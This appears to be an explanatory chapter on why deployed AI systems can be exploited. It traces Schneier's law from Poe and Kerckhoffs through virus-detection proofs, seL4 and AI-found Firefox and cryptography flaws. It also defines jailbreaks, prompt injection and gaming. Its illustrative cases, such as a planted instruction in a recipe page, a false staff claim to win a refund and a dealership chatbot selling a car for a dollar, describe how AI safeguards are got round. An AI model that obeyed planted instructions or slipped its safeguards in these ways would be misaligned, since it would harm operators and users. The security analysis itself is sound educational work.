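# Why Deployed AI Systems Can Be Exploited: Hacking, Gaming and Misuse by Determined Users

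## Deployed AI systems, their attackers, and the origin of the principle

A deployed AI system is a model together with the instructions, filters, tools and accounts through which the public or a company's customers use it. Examples include ChatGPT and AI agents that book travel or edit code by operating other software on someone's behalf. Some users want results that the builders tried to prevent, and a few will work for weeks to get them. Security engineers have a rule of thumb that whatever one person builds, another can break. The rule comes from cryptography, the craft of secret writing, where versions of it circulated long before electronic computers existed. These versions differ in meaning, and how much we can learn about AI from the rule depends on which version we use.

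### What a user deals with

The core of a deployed AI system is the model, here a large language model, which is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce text in reply. The company that trains the model is the developer. The operator, often a different company, builds a product on the model and writes instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. These instructions cover the product's purpose, its tone and the subjects to avoid, and users normally never see them. The developer shapes the model's behaviour earlier, during training, which includes refusal training to teach the model to decline harmful requests.

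Instructions from these different people can conflict, so developers rank them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a scheme in which every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Neither users nor operators can override the hard rule against helping someone make a bomb. The rule against abuse has less authority and a user can override it, so the model should generally agree if a user asks to be roasted. Text that the model comes across while working, such as a web page, has no authority. Under the 2025 version of the rules, the model should by default ignore any instructions in such text, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

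Refusal training is one safeguard, meaning a measure that aims to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers combine it with others. OpenAI's published rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2025), describes itself as "just one component of our overall safety strategy", and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which covers preparations for a 2026 model, lists further layers. One layer consists of safety classifiers, smaller models that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Some of OpenAI's newer classifiers check the main model's internal activity instead of its words. Another layer is offline detection, which looks for abuse after the conversation has taken place.

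Tools are software that a model can use, such as a web search, a mailbox or a payment system. They matter for security because they let the model act on a bad answer.

Finally, companies can act on accounts. The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a summary of an OpenAI statement, mentions disabling a user's account, banning the same person's other accounts and trying to stop new ones. Accounts also determine which abilities a user gets. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate tiers of access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra shows why. It says that, given the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

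To see the parts at work, imagine an airline whose website has an AI assistant, and a passenger who types that her Friday flight is cancelled and she would like to go on Saturday. Products differ in the details, but something like this happens:

1. The site checks her account: who she is, which bookings belong to her, whether the airline has banned her.
2. A safety classifier reads the message and lets it through.
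3. Software joins her message to the airline's instructions ("help with bookings; no refund above £200 without staff approval") and passes the whole to the model as one text.
4. The model finds nothing to refuse and calls the booking tool, which returns a list of Saturday flights. That list now joins the text in front of the model.
5. The model picks a flight and asks the tool to change the booking. The booking software, if its programmers were careful, checks again that the booking is hers.
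6. The model writes a reply, a classifier reads it, and the passenger sees it. A log stays behind for later monitoring.

The passenger wrote one piece of the text that the model worked from, the airline wrote another, and the booking system supplied a third. If the tool had been a web search, a stranger could have supplied that third piece. The checks also differ, because ordinary code can look up for certain whether a booking belongs to an account, while deciding whether a message is harmful takes judgment, and a classifier will sometimes get it wrong.

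### The vocabulary of attack

The airline wanted its assistant to refund no more than £200 without staff approval. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system violate a property it was meant to keep, such as this limit. The assistant has one if it accepts any passenger's unverified claim to work for the airline. An exploit is the input or procedure that uses the flaw to produce a result the designers did not want, such as a message in which a passenger claims to be staff to get a £300 refund. The flaw may exist for years before anyone writes that message.

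A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. If a developer trains a model never to reveal the endings of detective novels, a reader who rewords the question until the model names the murderer has found a jailbreak. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, a user asks for a summary of a pancake recipe, but the recipe page contains an instruction for any AI reader to finish with a poem about maple syrup, and the model adds the poem. This can happen because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. The user is the attacker in the first example and the victim in the second, so monitoring users for bad behavior helps against the jailbreak but does very little against the prompt injection.

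Whether a defense is good depends on the threat model, a statement of who might attack, with what access and budget, and what needs protecting. The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) gave an example in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. Alice uses software to hide a secret message in a picture of two giraffes and sends it to Bob. This may work against an eavesdropper who has no reason to wonder about the picture. The same software protects her poorly against police who already suspect her, own the software themselves, and notice that she has never sent anyone a picture of giraffes before. Similarly, a claim that an AI system is "secure" is incomplete if it doesn't specify the attacker.

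### From Poe's challenge to Schneier's law

Edgar Allan Poe made the boldest version of the claim in July 1841, in *A Few Words on Secret Writing*, an essay for *Graham's Magazine*. He asserted that "human ingenuity cannot concoct a cipher which human ingenuity cannot resolve". Trinity College's *Edgar Allen Poe and Cryptography* reports that he was already repeating this principle in a weekly paper in April 1840.

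Poe's evidence came from a contest in which he told the weekly's readers that he could solve any cipher of a certain simple type they sent him. He received about a hundred, some from people so confident that they tried to get him to bet on the result. Many broke his limits by using foreign languages, leaving out spaces or, in one case, mixing seven alphabets. By his account, he solved all but one, which he showed to be random characters with no meaning.

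This record is impressive, but it is thin evidence for a claim about every possible cipher. The entries came from newspaper readers, and Poe explained that the solver works from the regularities of language, which simple ciphers leave in place whatever the key. Scientific American's *A Cipher from Poe Solved at Last* recounts that Poe closed the contest by printing two more ciphers from a "Mr. W. B. Tyler", who may have been Poe himself. Baltimore Post-Examiner's *Edgar Allan Poe and cryptography* reports that one cipher Poe had failed to solve was solved in 2000. This doesn't refute Poe's claim, since somebody did eventually solve the cipher, but a century and a half of secrecy would be enough for most people.

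In *Picking Locks and Deciphering*, a chapter of his 1864 memoirs that Standard Ebooks reproduces, Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers, reported a maxim among decipherers that every cipher can be deciphered, and noted that locksmiths had a similar one. He himself thought that deciphering takes time, ingenuity and patience, and that very few ciphers are worth the trouble. He was most struck that everyone with even a moderate knowledge of the art felt sure they could construct a cipher nobody else could read, and that cleverer people were more strongly convinced of this.

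Babbage included himself. He and Davies Gilbert, president of the Royal Society, each claimed to have an absolutely inscrutable cipher. When they compared notes, they found they had thought of the same one and took this as confirmation. Many years later, Babbage was explaining the scheme to a friend, Dr. Fitton, when he glimpsed a way to defeat it. Fitton did not believe him and set him a test. Babbage first proved that the test message did not follow the agreed scheme (Fitton's sister had made a mistake in it), then solved both the faulty message and a corrected one by the evening of the next day. Although Babbage and Gilbert were both able people, their agreement that the cipher was safe was almost no evidence that it was, because they had arrived at the same idea and missed the same weakness.

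A designer may never find out that a system has been broken. In 1854 a Bristol dentist, John Thwaites, announced a new cipher. Babbage recognised it as the Vigenère cipher, which had resisted the best attempts to break it for 300 years, and Thwaites, annoyed, challenged him to break it. Babbage did, but nobody made the result public, according to Plan 28's *Babbage as code breaker* (2013). Friedrich Kasiski published his own solution nine years later. Until then, people who trusted the cipher had no new reason to doubt it, even though it had already been broken.

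The historian David Kahn summarized this in *The Codebreakers* (1967), writing that few false ideas have had so firm a hold on intelligent men as the belief that they could invent an unbreakable cipher if they only tried. In his 2011 post *Schneier's Law*, Schneier set Kahn's and Babbage's remarks beside his own version, which is slightly different and more useful.

That formulation dates from the October 1998 issue of Schneier's newsletter. He was seeing about two new ciphers from amateurs every week, and wrote them a memo. Anyone, beginner or expert, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break", he wrote. The hard part is creating one that nobody else can break after years of analysis, and the only way to show that an algorithm meets this standard is to have the best cryptographers spend years analyzing it. He said anyone could have come up with something like Twofish, a cipher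 that he and his colleagues had designed, and that its strength lay in the more than 1,000 hours spent trying to break it and its simplified variants. The memo also describes an amateur who kept bringing a cryptographer repaired versions of his broken cipher. The cryptographer finally offered him three envelopes, each containing a different attack. He told the amateur to take one and not return until he had found the other two attacks himself, and the amateur never came back.

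Cory Doctorow, a novelist then working for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, named the principle in a June 2004 talk against digital rights management (DRM), the software locks that publishers put on films and music. *Microsoft Research DRM talk* (Doctorow, 2004) gave the label "Schneier's Law" to the idea that any person can invent a security system too clever for that same person to break. Doctorow's wording covers all security systems, not only ciphers. Schneier had often put the idea that way himself and counts the extension as his own contribution. Doctorow concluded that designers can find their mistakes only by telling all the smart people they can find how the system works and asking them to break it. Otherwise, designers go on trusting the system while an attacker who broke it long ago quietly reads everything.

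Doctorow also said in that talk that with DRM, the attacker is the recipient, the same customer who bought the film. AI companies are in a similar position, since the people their safeguards restrain are often their own paying users. But a DVD buyer takes home the scrambled film, the method for unscrambling it and the key, while the user of a hosted chatbot can only send messages to a machine that the company runs. Schneier (1999), in *Security in the Real World*, compared a slot machine on a casino floor, among guards and cameras, with one that the casino lets a gambler take home for a month and then pays out on. A hosted chatbot is like the machine on the casino floor, while a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, is like the one the gambler takes home.

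### Kerckhoffs and the habit of publishing

Cryptographers had an older reason for letting strangers study their designs. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published *La cryptographie militaire* in a French military journal in 1883. He was dismayed by the state of French ciphers, and told of a coded dispatch that reached the war ministry on a Sunday, when the official with the key was away. A staff officer worked it out without the key in a few hours. (Luckily for France, he was the minister's son.)

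Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second, which became famous, was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By secrecy he meant keeping the tables, code dictionaries and devices secret, as distinct from the key. He reasoned that an army that wants all its officers to communicate in cipher has to give the apparatus to all of them, and may then lose it in any engagement where one of them fights, even if nobody betrays it. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were welcome to copy.

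In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) gives the modern version, that security must lie only in the choice of keys and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of cryptography, put it as "the enemy knows the system". A key is short and its owners can change it quickly if it leaks, but a design that thousands of people depend on is long and slow to change. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, note that people who cite Kerckhoffs often forget part of his third requirement, that the correspondents must be able to change the key at will.

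Assuming that the enemy knows a design is different from telling him. The assumption implies only that hiding the design gains little, since the enemy will learn it anyway. Schneier's law adds a reason to publish. Designers cannot judge the strength of their designs alone, so secrecy does a lot of harm by keeping away the people who could. Schneier's advice to amateurs therefore included "publish the cipher", and he observed that unpublished ciphers usually turn out to be very weak.

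The contest to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher for general use, ran on this basis. Teams from around the world submitted 15 designs for everyone to attack. Schneier reported that other cryptographers had broken four of them by June 1999, including one during the question session after its designers presented it. Presumably none of the four teams had been able to break its own design.

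Only part of this principle applies to AI. An operator should assume that users will learn the system's hidden instructions and work out roughly what its filters catch. But a chatbot's safeguards have no obvious counterpart to a cryptographic key, a small secret that can provide all the security and that the owner can quickly replace.

### What a builder can know

Poe's sentence and Schneier's look alike but differ logically. Poe claimed that for every cipher there is someone who can solve it, whereas Schneier claimed that for every designer there is a cipher that designer cannot solve. Schneier's claim would be true whether every cipher was eventually broken or many were unbreakable. In the same memo, he granted that people, including amateurs, occasionally design strong ciphers. Kerckhoffs was confident that a cipher with a fully public method could be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically,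 and the one-time pad is mathematically unbreakable under the right conditions.

The law is about evidence. Schneier objected in 2011 that people make a cipher they cannot break and "then use that as evidence they've created an unbreakable cipher". Ordinary testing doesn't provide good evidence of security either. Schneier pointed out that a thousand random people who use a product for a month can tell its maker whether it works, but will learn next to nothing about whether it is secure. He therefore asks anyone who hands over a system and vouches for it, "Who the hell are you?", by which he means what systems they have broken.

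When an AI company reports that its own staff tried and failed to jailbreak a new model, the value of the report depends on who tried, for how long, with what access, and what they had managed to break before. If the testers had little skill, time or access, the company does not know whether its safeguards hold. The claim that the safeguards will fail needs a separate argument about attackers and the systems they face.

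## The argument that anything built can be broken

People who say that anything built can be broken may mean any of three things, and it is easy to defend a modest one and then go on to use a bold one:

- The flaw claim: every system has a flaw that someone could exploit.
- The budget claim: every system falls to an attacker who can spend enough.
- The doubt claim: no builder can be sure that a system has no flaw.

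A locksmith could make a perfect lock and have no way of telling that it is perfect. The claim that everything built has a flaw would be false of that lock, but the claim that no one can be sure a design is flawless would still be true. Schneier's law, that anyone can design something they themselves cannot break, is similar to the second claim but doesn't support the first. It also doesn't support a third claim, that an attacker with enough resources can break anything. That claim can be true even of a flawless design, since an attacker who finds nothing wrong with a cipher can still try every key or bribe the clerk who keeps it.

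The claim that a large enough budget can break any system can't be tested until someone says how much is enough, because any system that survives can be said not to have met a rich enough attacker. For example, if the best attack on a cipher with a 128-bit key, a common size, is to try every key, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 keys to try. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need more than ten trillion years, or several hundred times the age of the universe, to try them all. A sufficient budget exists in theory, but a bank that uses the cipher has no reason to worry about this attack. An attacker might still get in through a clerk.

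### What the premises support

The usual argument has four premises: builders overlook things, complexity adds flaws, one flaw is enough, and the attacker moves after the defender.

Builders do overlook flaws, and so do the experts who check their work. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand future quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review and was being evaluated by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US cryptographic standards. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had worked on HAWK for about 60 hours, largely on its own, and found a hidden symmetry that roughly halves the key's effective strength (Birch, 2026, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*). For the smallest test version, the number of operations needed to recover a secret key fell from about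 2^64 to 2^38, a 67-million-fold reduction. The designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

This is good evidence for the doubt claim, because HAWK's designers had about as much reassurance as review can give, and the flaw was there throughout. But it doesn't establish the flaw claim, because people don't overlook something every time.

The argument from complexity comes closer to showing that every system has an exploitable flaw. Suppose each part of a system has one chance in 10,000 of containing such a flaw, independently of the others. The chance that a system with n parts has no flaw is then (1 − 1/10,000)^n, which is 99% for 100 parts and about one in 22,000 for 100,000 parts. Real flaws cluster, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why engineers who work on large programs believe the claim and are nearly always right. The same assumption counts against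 the claim when a system is small.

In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, the security researcher Thomas Dullien says he thinks programs become exploitable at a much lower level of complexity than most people realize. In his view, attackers with enough time to prepare can exploit most programs, and even a program that consists of little more than a list with standard operations can be exploitable.

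Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, an April 2026 post from the makers of the Firefox browser, makes the standard argument that attackers "only need to find one chink in the armor", while defenders have to cover all of it. This supports the budget claim, since attacking takes less work than defending. But the same post describes why one flaw often isn't enough. Firefox runs each website inside a sandbox, a compartment with few privileges, so an attacker who finds a bug in the code that displays pages usually needs a second bug to get out. Each layer of this kind increases the resources an attack requires, but doesn't change whether flaws exist.

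Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, described a virus whose first line is 1234567 and a defense that refuses to run any program with that first line. The defense works until the attacker learns about it and changes the line to 123456. Cohen concluded that some virus will get around any particular defense. He also accepted the reverse, that some defense will catch any particular virus, so the outcome depends on who moves last.

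Attackers often move last. Dullien describes a long history in which defenders publish a protection against memory attacks and others then publish ways around it. A protection that blocks only one technique forces the attacker to develop a new one, which the attacker may then reuse many times. But a company that runs its own service can change it the same evening it discovers an attack. The premise that attackers move last is strongest where the defender can't respond, as with a chip inside a pacemaker, or with encrypted messages that an eavesdropper recorded years ago and still has.

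Together, the premises make a strong case that most large systems have flaws and that attacking them is easier than defending them, but they do not show that every system can be broken.

### Cohen's proof and its limits

Mathematics sometimes looks as if it could supply the missing "every". The result people cite most often is Cohen's. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one, and asked whether a detector could tell viruses from all other programs by examining them. His proof that none can do so without error is short:

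1. Suppose that someone has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes and always answers correctly whether the program is a virus.
2. Write a new program, CV, that begins by running D on CV itself.
3. Build CV so that it infects nothing if D answers "virus", and infects other programs if D answers "not a virus".
4. If D answers "virus", CV is harmless and D is wrong. If D answers "not a virus", CV spreads and D is wrong again. So D cannot exist.

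Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, reaches the same conclusion from the best-known undecidable problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Given any program P, one can build a larger program that first runs P and then infects a file. The larger program diverts P's changes to files to a scratch copy, so P itself can infect nothing. The larger program is therefore a virus exactly when P stops. A perfect virus detector could then determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

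Evans's version makes it easier to see how far the result extends, since very little in it depends on viruses. A general theorem, Rice's, covers any behavior that some programs have and others lack. "Lets a stranger read the owner's files" is one such behavior. So no tool will ever take an arbitrary program and report, always and without error, whether an attacker could exploit it. This supports the doubt claim. (Researchers have since proved related results about language models.)

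The theorem supports the argument less than it may seem to, though, because it doesn't rule out a detector that is right nearly all the time. The detector's makers can also choose which mistakes it makes. At the extreme, a detector that calls every program a virus never misses one. A more useful detector accepts only programs it can show to be safe and rejects the rest, including many harmless ones.

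Evans mentions two more ways around the proof. First, the proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real machine has. In principle, one could run a program on a real machine until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would settle the question. This is impractical, because even a machine with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Second, and much more important, a defender can change the conditions a suspicious program runs under instead of judging the program, for example by letting it write only to copies of files. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a defense that watches and restrains behavior couldn't be perfect. The difficulty is defining bad behavior precisely enough to stop all of it without also stopping useful programs.

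Cohen was too optimistic when he wrote that no infection could escape every possible detector. That holds for a virus that stays the same, but David Chess and Steve White published a result in 2000 showing that undetectable viruses exist. Some viruses change form as they spread in such a way that no program can recognize every form of that single virus without error. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) presents this result alongside Cohen's.

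The biggest limitation of these theorems is that they are about a tool that must handle any program it is given. A builder can instead choose one program because she can prove things about it, and builders do this all the time.

### Three systems with proofs

Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that the one-time pad, a cipher, reveals nothing about a message's contents to an attacker who intercepts it. The sender and receiver share a list of random letters as long as the message. The sender shifts each letter of the message by the matching letter of the pad (A shifts by 0, B by 1 and so on, starting again after Z), and the receiver shifts it back.

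Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts KQB. If the pad was MMJ, the message was YES. If the pad was XQD, the message was NAY. Every other three-letter word also has exactly one pad that would have produced KQB, and all pads are equally likely. The eavesdropper therefore knows no more about the content than before the interception:

P(message | intercepted text) = P(message)

Computing power doesn't help. An attacker with an infinitely fast machine could try every pad, but would only get a list of all the three-letter words, with no way to tell which one was sent. When its conditions are met, the pad is a counterexample to both the flaw claim and the budget claim.

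The conditions for perfect secrecy with a one-time pad are hard to meet. The pad must be truly random, at least as long as everything the two parties will ever send with it, secret from everyone else, and never used twice. The length requirement is unavoidable, because Shannon also proved that any cipher with perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Sending a gigabyte this way therefore requires first delivering a gigabyte of key in secret. In the 1940s, Soviet officials used some pads more than once, which Shannon's proof does not cover, and American codebreakers were able to read parts of the messages.

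Even perfect use of a one-time pad protects only the message's secrecy. An attacker without the pad who guesses that the message is YES can change the encrypted letters in transit so that the recipient reads NAY.

The second example is working software. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what every other program can touch. In 2009 Gerwin Klein, Gernot Heiser and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, finished a computer-checked proof that the C code of a small kernel called seL4, about 8,700 lines, behaves exactly as a formal specification describes. This rules out entire classes of common flaws, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and the work took around 20 person-years, including the tools. The team also found more than a hundred defects that testing had missed.

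The flaw claim doesn't obviously apply to those 8,700 lines. But the original proof assumed the correctness of the compiler that translates the C code into machine code, a few hundred lines of assembly code, the start-up code, and the hardware. Later work extended the proof to the machine code on some processors, but this kind of proof can't show that a physical chip matches its description. In 2018 researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, weaknesses in mainstream processors that let a program infer other programs' secrets from tiny differences in timing. The seL4 proof doesn't model timing, so a secret could leak on an affected processor even though the proof is correct.

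A proof of this kind also checks code against a specification that people wrote. If the specification permits something they would not have wanted, the kernel will permit it too.

Dullien explains what an exploit is, using an example that is much smaller than seL4 but faces a stronger attacker. He starts with the intended machine, the one the programmer meant to build, which has a set of states and rules for moving between them. In his example, the machine stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets. Anyone who submits a stored password gets the matching secret, and the machine then deletes the pair. Its one security property is that nobody can do better than guess. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so an attacker who makes n attempts should have a chance of at most n/2^32 of getting someone else's secret.

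The intended machine isn't available as hardware, so the programmer writes a program that makes a general-purpose computer imitate it. Most of the time, the computer is either in a state that corresponds to one of the intended machine's states or in a brief step on the way to one. But the computer has vastly more states than the imitation needs, and Dullien calls the leftover ones weird states. A programmer's mistake or a hardware fault can put the program in one.

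Once a program is in an unintended state, it keeps applying its normal rules to contents they weren't designed for. Each further input still changes the state, so whoever sends the inputs is in effect programming an unfamiliar computer that the developer built by accident. Dullien calls this computer the weird machine. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that violates a security property of the intended machine.

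This explains why experts are bad at judging whether a known bug is dangerous. They are trying to prove that no harmful program exists for a computer that nobody has programmed and whose instructions people can only discover by experiment. Dullien lists cases, from mail servers to random memory errors, in which much of the profession was wrongly convinced that attackers could not exploit a bug.

He then wrote the password program in two versions and assumed the same attacker for both. This attacker can stop the program at any moment, flip any one bit of memory outside the processor's few registers, and let the program continue. Real attackers rarely have this much control. One version stores the pairs in a plain row of memory cells and searches the row from the start every time. The other is faster and uses linked lists, in which each entry holds the address of the next. In the linked-list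 version, the attacker can get someone else's secret by flipping one bit in an address.

In the plain version, flipping one bit gains the attacker almost nothing, at most the equivalent of about 10,000 extra guesses among 4.3 billion possible passwords. Dullien's proof divides the possible effects of the flip into five cases. In three, the program ends up in another legitimate state, which an attacker who can't flip bits could also have reached with at most 10,000 extra messages. In the other two, it enters a weird state, such as one with the same password stored twice. From there it can only stay in that kind of state or return to normal, and it never outputs anything that an ordinary attacker couldn't have obtained.

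The proof covers only one flipped bit and assumes that the program is secure when nobody touches its memory. It also relies on two statements about reachable states that Dullien doesn't prove. He tells readers to verify them by inspecting the code, which is feasible because the code is 45 lines long. The plain version is slower, since it may have to search all 5,000 places for each request.

Both versions do the same job, and a user could tell them apart only by timing them. Whether an attacker could exploit the program depended on a choice of data structure that most programmers would make for convenience. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system is exploitable simply because someone built it.

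### Finding all the flaws in a browser

Nobody has proved that Firefox is free of exploitable flaws. It contains decades of code in C++, a language in which memory errors are easy to make, and Mozilla says it can't stop everything to rewrite it. Until recently, Mozilla and its peers accepted that some flaws would remain, and tried to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited funds could afford one, and even they would hesitate to waste it.

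Mozilla changed its mind in April 2026. It had already scanned Firefox with an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, and fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla wrote that a single such bug in a well-defended target would have caused an emergency in 2025.

Mozilla argues that attackers used to have the advantage because automated tools found only some bugs, and finding others took skilled people reading the code slowly. An attacker could spend months of expert effort on finding one bug that the defender's tools had missed. Now, Mozilla says, a model can do the experts' work across the whole browser. Mozilla had found no kind of vulnerability that people can find but the model can't. It had also seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so it doubts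 that future models will find strange new kinds. Firefox was designed in modules so that people could reason about it. Mozilla concludes that the "defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all.

The first half of that conclusion is safe to accept, since a finite program has finitely many defects. I expect most of the disagreement to be about the second half.

It is harder to know that a search for bugs is complete than to carry one out. When a model finds nothing more, that is evidence only about the bugs it can find. One model's scan led to 22 fixes, and a stronger model then found 271 more vulnerabilities within two releases. The next model might find three, or another 271. Comparing a model with human experts doesn't show that the search is complete either, because a model that learned from human writing could share a blind spot with the experts, much as Babbage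 and Gilbert shared one with their cipher.

Firefox also keeps changing. Mozilla cautions that as AI writes more of the code, programs may outgrow human comprehension, and bugs may become more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them. Mozilla therefore calls it essential to keep critical software understandable to people. Its expectation that there will be no incomprehensible bugs depends on the code being comprehensible.

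Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favors defenders if they can patch and get the patches to users quickly. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers could use before the maker has a fix.) A browser that updates itself meets this condition about as well as any software does. Where updates arrive slowly, a fix can do harm, because attackers can learn from it where to look on every machine that hasn't installed it.

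Even with these reservations, Mozilla's experience weakens the premise that attackers have the easier job. Their advantage depended on the tools available at the time, which have since changed.

### A weakness that was always there

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had discovered, while testing unreleased models, that part of the cryptography behind internet security is weaker than people had believed. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself and "have always existed". The companies named no algorithm and are keeping their methods private. They see no immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer, rely on different mathematics, and are meant to resist quantum computers.

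Three days later, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relayed a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the flaw affects a weaker version of elliptic curve cryptography. This method dates from the 1980s, came into wide use in the early 2000s, and protects web browsing, messaging and banking apps.

Most cryptography in daily use has no proof like Shannon's theorem behind it. It relies on mathematical problems that look hard but that nobody has proved to be hard. People trust it because attacks on it have failed. As the two companies put it, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Schneier asked for the same test in his memo to amateurs. If the newspaper's sources are right, a method in wide use for about twenty years had a weakness all along, which is a very good example of the doubt claim.

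It is much weaker evidence for the flaw claim, since other methods have not been broken. Outsiders also learn little from it about the budget claim. The phrase "no immediate threat" suggests that an attack would still be expensive or difficult, but they cannot estimate the cost while the methods are secret.

Mozilla could fix a bug by changing Firefox, but a flaw in the mathematics can't be patched, so everyone who uses an affected method has to replace it in every product that contains it. Such a replacement is far from the quick patch that Schneier's condition requires. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that on December 2 the National Security Agency told operators of sensitive US systems to inventory their public-key algorithms and deal with equipment that they can't patch. US federal agencies have until 2030 to finish the move, and Google has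 set itself a deadline of 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI, which found the weaknesses, expect to need until the first half of 2027 for their own systems.

The replacements aren't beyond doubt either. Earlier the same week, Anthropic published a separate attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of the new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, judged the attack far from practical. It needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already out of reach. But the group thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon, and Otto reports that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. The group still recommends moving to the new standards, and encourages designers to combine schemes with different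 mathematical foundations and make each one quick to replace. This is sensible advice for people who accept the doubt claim but still have something to protect.

### Which claim survives

The claim that every built system has a flaw is false, because the one-time pad is a counterexample as long as its users keep to its conditions. The claim is still a sensible working assumption about any large program that hasn't been proven free of flaws, which includes nearly all the software people use.

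The claim that a large enough budget can break any system also fails against the secrecy of a one-time pad. For other systems, the claim means little unless it includes a figure. It then becomes an estimate of what an attack would cost, which people can measure and defenders can try to raise. Perhaps the claim is closest to the truth for whole organizations, since they employ people who can be bribed.

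The claim that nobody can be sure a system is secure holds if it means that failed attacks, however many and however expert, never establish that no flaw remains. If "sure" means immune to any possible error, the claim is empty, because nobody is sure of anything in that sense. A proof can establish that no flaw remains, but only for the property it covers and under the assumptions it makes. The people who rely on the system then have to check those assumptions against real hardware, real staff and what they actually wanted. Nobody has such a proof for the language model inside a chatbot, so a company that calls its safeguards sound is relying on failed attacks.

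## Hacking, gaming and misuse: three ways to exploit a system

In December 2023 a car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a new Chevrolet for a dollar, and the company behind the chatbot announced that every attempt to hack it had failed. Both can be true, because people use "hack" for several kinds of exploitation. A company that says attacks failed therefore has to define what would have counted as a successful one. A remedy that works against one kind of exploitation can also be useless against another.

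### Two questions

Two questions separate the kinds. Did the system leave its specification, the statement of what it must and must not do? And did the outcome defeat the purpose for which the designers built it? The airline assistant that may refund up to £200 without staff approval can serve as an example of each kind:

- Direct hacking is making a system do something its specification forbids. A passenger falsely claims to be staff, and the assistant pays her £300.
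- Gaming is following a system's rules while shaping one's inputs to get an outcome the rules were not meant to give. A passenger splits a £300 claim into two claims of £150, and the assistant pays both.
- Misuse of intended capabilities is using a system in the way its builders intended, for a harmful end. A smuggler books a flight for his courier.

In direct hacking, the system violates its specification. In gaming, the system follows its specification but fails to achieve the designers' purpose, as when the airline wanted a member of staff to look at large refunds and nobody did. In misuse, the system follows its specification and does its job, but someone is harmed.

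These definitions only work if a system's purpose means the job it does, such as selling seats to people who pay for them. If the airline's purpose also included not helping smugglers, the smuggler would defeat that purpose, and misuse would become a kind of gaming.

A system can also violate its specification without defeating anyone's purpose. When a locksmith picks a lock for an owner who is locked out, the lock opens without its key, as the owner wants. This is still direct hacking, because a burglar could use the same flaw. The two questions are about the system and the outcome, so they don't settle who behaved badly, since the locksmith did nothing wrong by hacking the lock and the smuggler did wrong without hacking anything.

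### Schneier's wider sense of "hack"

Bruce Schneier uses the word "hack" much more broadly. In *The Big Idea*, Schneier (2023) defines a hack as "something a system permits, but that is unanticipated and unwanted by its designers". By this definition, the tax code has vulnerabilities (loopholes), exploits (tax avoidance strategies) and even black-hat hackers (accountants and tax attorneys). In *A Hacker's Mind*, Schneier adds the example of a Formula 1 team that turned up in 1975 with a six-wheeled car. The rule book did not specify how many wheels a car could have, though everyone thought six was against the rules.

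The broad definition helps people see that any set of rules attracts attackers, including rules that no computer enforces. It also raises the question of whether to keep an exploit, which security engineers rarely ask. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* lists dunking in basketball and bank certificates of deposit among Schneier's examples of hacks that became normal.

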